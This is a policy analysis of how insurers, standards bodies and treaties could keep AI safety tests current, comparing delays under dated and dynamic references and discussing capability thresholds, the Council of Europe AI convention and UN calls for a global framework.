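AI developers may lose little by waiting for a safety standard, but insurers can give them or their customers a reason to want one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers should treat an audit against a credible standard as evidence of lower risk, and perhaps as a condition of cover. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (now UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

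Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues think AI agents are changing too fast for this. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a 36-month standards project, growing from one hour to 512 hours, for example. Over three months it would grow by a factor of only 1.7, so a standard updated quarterly would fall much less far behind.

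The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes its own standard for agents and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the incentive is plausible, because insurers, unlike standards committees, pay for the accidents that result when they accept a weak standard.

But insurers may not currently be demanding enough. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

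Insurers' incentive is also weakest for the worst accidents. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has limited reason to care whether the damage is ten times its capital or a thousand times. Trout and colleagues say that risks such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control over AI would need special arrangements, including government backing. Insurance may therefore improve standards for everyday agent failures sooner than it improves tests for catastrophic abilities.

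### Which delays remain?

Zero drafts shorten the drafting stage but leave the ballots and most of the opportunities for dispute. Adopting a finished document removes more of the committee's work, though later editions of the standard can fall behind the original document. Protocols that spread through use avoid nearly all the formal delays because companies want their products to connect. Safety tests don't give them that incentive.

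Company groups and government institutes can skip the international ballots, so they are the most promising sources of early test methods for frontier models. They still have to work out how to measure a dangerous ability, which can take longer than writing the method down. They also can't give their documents legal force. The EU's Code of Practice had a legal role within months because the AI Act had already provided for it. Without a provision like that, a quickly written document has to wait for a legislator, regulator or standards body to take it up.

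## Does handing detail to standards bodies relieve a treaty of the pacing problem?

It can, but only slightly at current speeds, and one common way of citing standards makes the lag longer. The rough estimate below compares treaties that cite standards with a treaty that governments amend themselves. A new test would take effect about five months sooner under a treaty with a dynamic reference, which automatically follows each new edition of a standard, and about 20 months later under one with a dated reference, which fixes one edition.

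### Relief, relocation or addition

Supporters of delegation expect it to ease the pacing problem because the treaty states duties that rarely need to change, while experts keep the details current. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) proposes international standards as a way to coordinate AI research and development between countries, and *AI & Global Governance* (Cihon, 2019) presents them as an agile tool and a first step towards guardrails. Speakers at a Geneva meeting in January 2026 took a similar view, according to ISO and World Bank's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* (2026). They said that for AI, laws based on principles, backed by adaptable standards and real enforcement, could balance innovation with risk. Even so, participants said that standards for emerging technology need to come faster.

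Sceptics reply that delegation only moves the delay to the standards committee, which is slow too. The committee may also be working on something other than frontier safety. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that international AI standards have mostly concerned market efficiency and ethics, and that people who want standards for frontier safety often don't make clear what kind they mean.

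Handing detail to standards bodies also hands them power. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation. *Harmonising AI* (2021) found that this feature of the draft had provoked little academic debate, even though it brought together economic interests and long-established standards bodies.

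On the third view, delegation adds a delay, because the treaty must also wait for a second slow process. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, point out that a rule can't refer to a benchmark that doesn't exist. Their example is the watermark, a hidden signal that identifies AI-generated content. The EU and California both require marking to be as robust as technically feasible, but no standard specifies how much editing a watermark must survive.

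Nemecek and colleagues tested four watermarking systems on five samples each, altering every sample in two ordinary ways, such as paraphrasing a text or compressing an image. For text and audio, they detected the watermark in nine of ten original samples but in only one of 20 altered ones. For images and video, they detected it in all ten originals and 19 of 20 altered samples. The test was small, but it suggests that a standard could separate strong watermarks from weak ones. No such standard exists yet, so providers in the EU use their own tests. California, which has moved the start of its law to match the EU's, also lacks a common benchmark.

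### A treaty without tests

The first binding international treaty on AI avoids the wait for standards by not specifying any tests. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted the convention in May 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each country decides how.

In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) gives technical standards a supporting role. They can fill gaps where the rules offer too little guidance and help people check whether a system is reliable. It adds that standards bodies should write them openly and in line with human rights law, but the convention doesn't make any standard compulsory.

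The convention's drafters tried to make it last by keeping it broad. It covers AI systems from design to retirement and borrows a definition of AI that they considered abstract enough to survive new technology. A new kind of model is therefore unlikely to make the convention obsolete, but two countries could apply very different tests to the same model and both comply.

The parties would find it hard to add a common test later. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, the kind a test for frontier models would need often. A conference of the parties can discuss new technology and recommend how to interpret the convention, but its recommendations aren't binding and it has no fixed meeting schedule.

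Ratification has also been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, two years after its adoption (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania signed a month later, the convention had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among those that had signed but not ratified.

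### Counting the months

Suppose a new kind of model makes a treaty's safety test useless. Somebody must notice the problem, write a new test and bring it under the treaty, and developers may need time to adjust before the new test becomes mandatory. The table adds up the months these steps take under four kinds of treaty.

| Step | Governments amend the treaty | Dated reference | Dynamic reference | Dynamic reference, standard on a fixed timetable |
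|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Writing the test | 29 | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bringing it under the treaty | 24 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Transition | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **64** | **84** | **59** | **54** |

Most of the inputs come from real cases, but applying them to a future AI treaty involves assumptions.

| Input | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing, 11 months | from ChatGPT's release to the start of SC 42's amendment on generative AI | governments and other committees notice equally fast |
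| Governments write, 29 months | from the outline of the Council of Europe's convention (Dec 2021) to its adoption (May 2024) | an amendment with a test takes as long |
| Committee writes, 42 months | middle of SC 42's median range of 40 to 44 months | a revision takes as long as a new standard |
| Fixed timetable, 37 months | 3GPP's average wait for the next release (10) and writing time for Release 17 (27) | an AI committee can match 3GPP |
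| Ratification, 24 months | from the convention's adoption to EU ratification | every other party ratifies by then |
| Updating a dated reference, 31 months | the Radio Regulations' update on ships' identity numbers | an AI treaty takes as long |
| Automatic uptake, 0 months | – | the treaty accepts each edition on publication |
| Transition, 6 months | – | developers need six months; on the first two routes, the wait for uptake already gives them notice |

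Writing the test takes the most time in all four cases. It accounts for 45% of the total when governments amend the treaty and 71% with an ordinary dynamic reference.

Delegation through a dynamic reference saves time if the committee's extra drafting and the transition together take less time than the ratification they replace. Here the committee takes 13 months longer to draft than the governments would, and the transition adds six. Those 19 months replace 24 months of ratification, so delegation saves five months. The saving disappears if the committee takes 47 months or more to draft, and SC 42's terminology standard took at least 51.

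The delays in standards-writing and treaty-making add up most clearly when a treaty cites a specific dated edition of a standard, because the committee must first revise the standard and the treaty's members must then accept the new edition.

The fixed timetable saves only another five months, because a new subject still has to wait for the next release. The 37 months also exclude preliminary studies, so standardizing a test for an unfamiliar ability could easily take longer, as standardizing satellite links did at 3GPP.

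The comparison probably understates how long direct amendment would take. The Council of Europe's negotiators agreed on general principles, and they might have needed much longer to agree on a test. If governments took 42 months to write one, as SC 42 does, the total would rise to 77 months and a dynamic reference would save 18 months. A single party could also block the amendment indefinitely by refusing to accept it.

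However, an AI treaty could use tacit acceptance, as the dangerous goods code for ships does, instead of making every party ratify every change. If tacit acceptance took 12 months, governments could introduce a new test in 52 months, slightly sooner than by either dynamic route. The case for delegation therefore depends partly on how hard the treaty is to amend.

None of these clauses shortens the first step. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed. A permanent body that kept testing new models could shorten the 11 months, but it would help just as much if governments amended the treaty themselves.

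### When does delegation help more?

Delegation is more useful for small revisions than for new subjects. Suppose a test still works but its questions have become too easy. If the committee keeps the questions in a database, ISO and IEC's procedure for changing one item takes 28 weeks, or about six months. If it also took three months to notice the problem and three for developers to adjust, the new questions would apply after 12 months under a dynamic reference. If governments had to make the change themselves, and took three months to notice the problem, six to agree on new questions and 24 to ratify them, it would take 33 months.

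A dated reference would lose this advantage, because the same small change would take 40 months. If a treaty delegates routine updates, they therefore have to take effect automatically or after a short period for objections.

The first edition is a separate case because there is no older test to use while it is being written. On the same figures, a new treaty would take 53 months from outline to ratification, and its first standard would take 42. If the committee started only after ratification, the test would be ready after 95 months, nearly eight years. If both started together, the standard would be ready 11 months before the treaty was ratified.

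A treaty can reduce the harm from a late standard by making the duty apply anyway, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk duties. The treaty could, for example, require developers to satisfy a national authority with their own evidence until a common test exists. Some authorities would be easier to satisfy than others, but developers would have a reason to finish the common test, since they would otherwise face a different demand in each country.

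### Who sets the pass mark?

Some decisions should not be left to a standards committee, even a fast one. One example is setting a capability threshold, the level of ability above which extra rules apply to a model. Suppose a treaty bans the release of any model that gives "substantial help" to someone making a biological weapon. In a trial, volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless ten-step procedure. On average, they complete three steps without the model and five with it.

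Experts can decide how many volunteers to recruit, how long they get and what counts as a completed step. They are also best placed to judge how well the harmless procedure represents a dangerous one. But they have no special authority to decide whether two extra steps amount to substantial help. The company can release the model if the threshold is three extra steps, but not if it is one.

Setting an acceptable level of risk is even more clearly a political choice. Suppose a certain accident would kill a million people. Limiting its yearly probability to one in a million would allow one expected death a year, while a limit of one in 10,000 would allow 100. Scientists can try to estimate the probability of the accident, though they can't yet do so anywhere near this precisely for frontier models. The choice between the two limits depends on how much risk people will tolerate and how much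 worse they consider one huge disaster than many small accidents.

Governments could write such a limit into the treaty, because public tolerance for risk changes more slowly than AI does. Capability thresholds are harder to place because they involve a political choice but can also go out of date quickly. If freely available models already provide two extra steps of help, banning another model that does the same achieves less than it used to.

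One solution is for the committee to write the method and the treaty's members to vote on the threshold at regular meetings. Nemecek and colleagues give a domestic precedent, the US Clean Air Act, which directs a public agency to set pollutant levels instead of setting them itself. An international version would need a faster decision rule than unanimous consent, or the threshold would go out of date while governments argued.

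Countries may also want different thresholds. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* that worldwide standards need to allow for societies that balance rights differently. This is reasonable for a hiring system that one country uses on its own residents, but it works less well for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one country's lenient threshold would put all the others at risk.

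### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to the UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica (2026), he asked countries to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline.

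Guterres's proposal includes common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). As reported, he did not assign the work of writing these methods to a particular body in either speech. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to carry out the proposal.

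SC 42 needs much more than a year to write a standard. Its most relevant project, on testing systems that answer written prompts, will probably not be finished before the second half of 2028. A framework agreed by November 2027 could cite ISO/IEC 42001, but that is a management-system standard, not a test of models. Governments could also borrow tests from AI institutes, or agree on the duties first and add a common test later.

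In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026) propose a common safety baseline that draws on earlier international agreements and on ISO and NIST standards. They also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed capability thresholds before release. Basing the baseline on existing documents would save time, but the existing standards offer processes and vocabulary more than thresholds, so the thresholds would still need new work.

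Nemecek and colleagues say that benchmarks have to be consolidated before regulators can set thresholds against them, which supports the argument that standards bodies should move first. ISO, IEC and ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025 and issued a joint statement that stressed human rights and broad participation. Both aims would make the standards more legitimate, but probably not quicker to write.

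Standards bodies may also have little reason to move first. According to a summary of Cihon's report in Finadium's *FHI*, market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far removed from a sale. For instance, a company that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratories has no customer asking for a safety certificate. Treaties can help spread standards that already exist, according to the same summary.

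A standards committee may see no demand for a test until a treaty requires one, but the treaty can't cite the test until the committee finishes it. Governments could break this deadlock by requesting and funding the test when they open negotiations, rather than two years later, as the Commission did with the AI Act.

Canada has proposed a different institution, an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that countries need to set up a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Three civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support the proposal (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If governments gave such a board permanent staff and access to models, it could watch for tests that had stopped working. It might also be better suited than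 a standards committee to setting capability thresholds, but that would depend on who sat on it and how they voted.

### Who gets a say?

Another reason to hesitate over delegation is that many countries may lack the experts to take part. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, brought together 170 countries, according to Finlay. Guterres said that 111 of them, about two-thirds, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Few of those 111 are likely to have experts ready to join a committee on testing frontier models. Participants at the ISO and World Bank meeting made a similar complaint about standards in general, that many developing countries adopt them to gain access to markets but have little part in writing them.

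This can make the tests worse as well as less fair. According to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, described by allAfrica, models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A committee without speakers of those languages might write a test that a model passes in English while giving dangerous answers in Haitian Creole.

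Countries also need laboratories and staff to run the tests. According to ISO and the World Bank, small national institutions often combine several jobs, such as testing and certification, which limits what they can do and may create conflicts of interest. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society can attend the UN talks. A treaty that relied on standards could extend such a fund to cover attendance at the committees that write them, though this would probably slow the committees down. The fund could also pay for free access to the texts.

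Political rivalry may be harder to solve with money. In September 2026, 20 countries including Canada called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The EU renewed its efforts after the US midterm elections in November. Uuk reports that the Commission's president saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time.

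Standards bodies have an advantage here because they can keep working while diplomats disagree. American experts can help write a test in SC 42 even if their government opposes a treaty. But a treaty that gave the test legal force would give governments more reason to fight over it. Suppose leading models from three countries provide one, two and four extra steps of help in the biological trial. A limit of three steps would stop only the third country's model, and all three delegations would know that when they voted.

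A country that lost such a vote might turn to its own standards. In February 2026 Guterres warned that regions with incompatible policies and technical standards would face higher costs and weaker safety, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). The United Nations reported that one of its advisory bodies had proposed a Standards Exchange in 2024 to make standards more compatible. But the exchange would be of limited help if countries disagreed about how much risk to accept.
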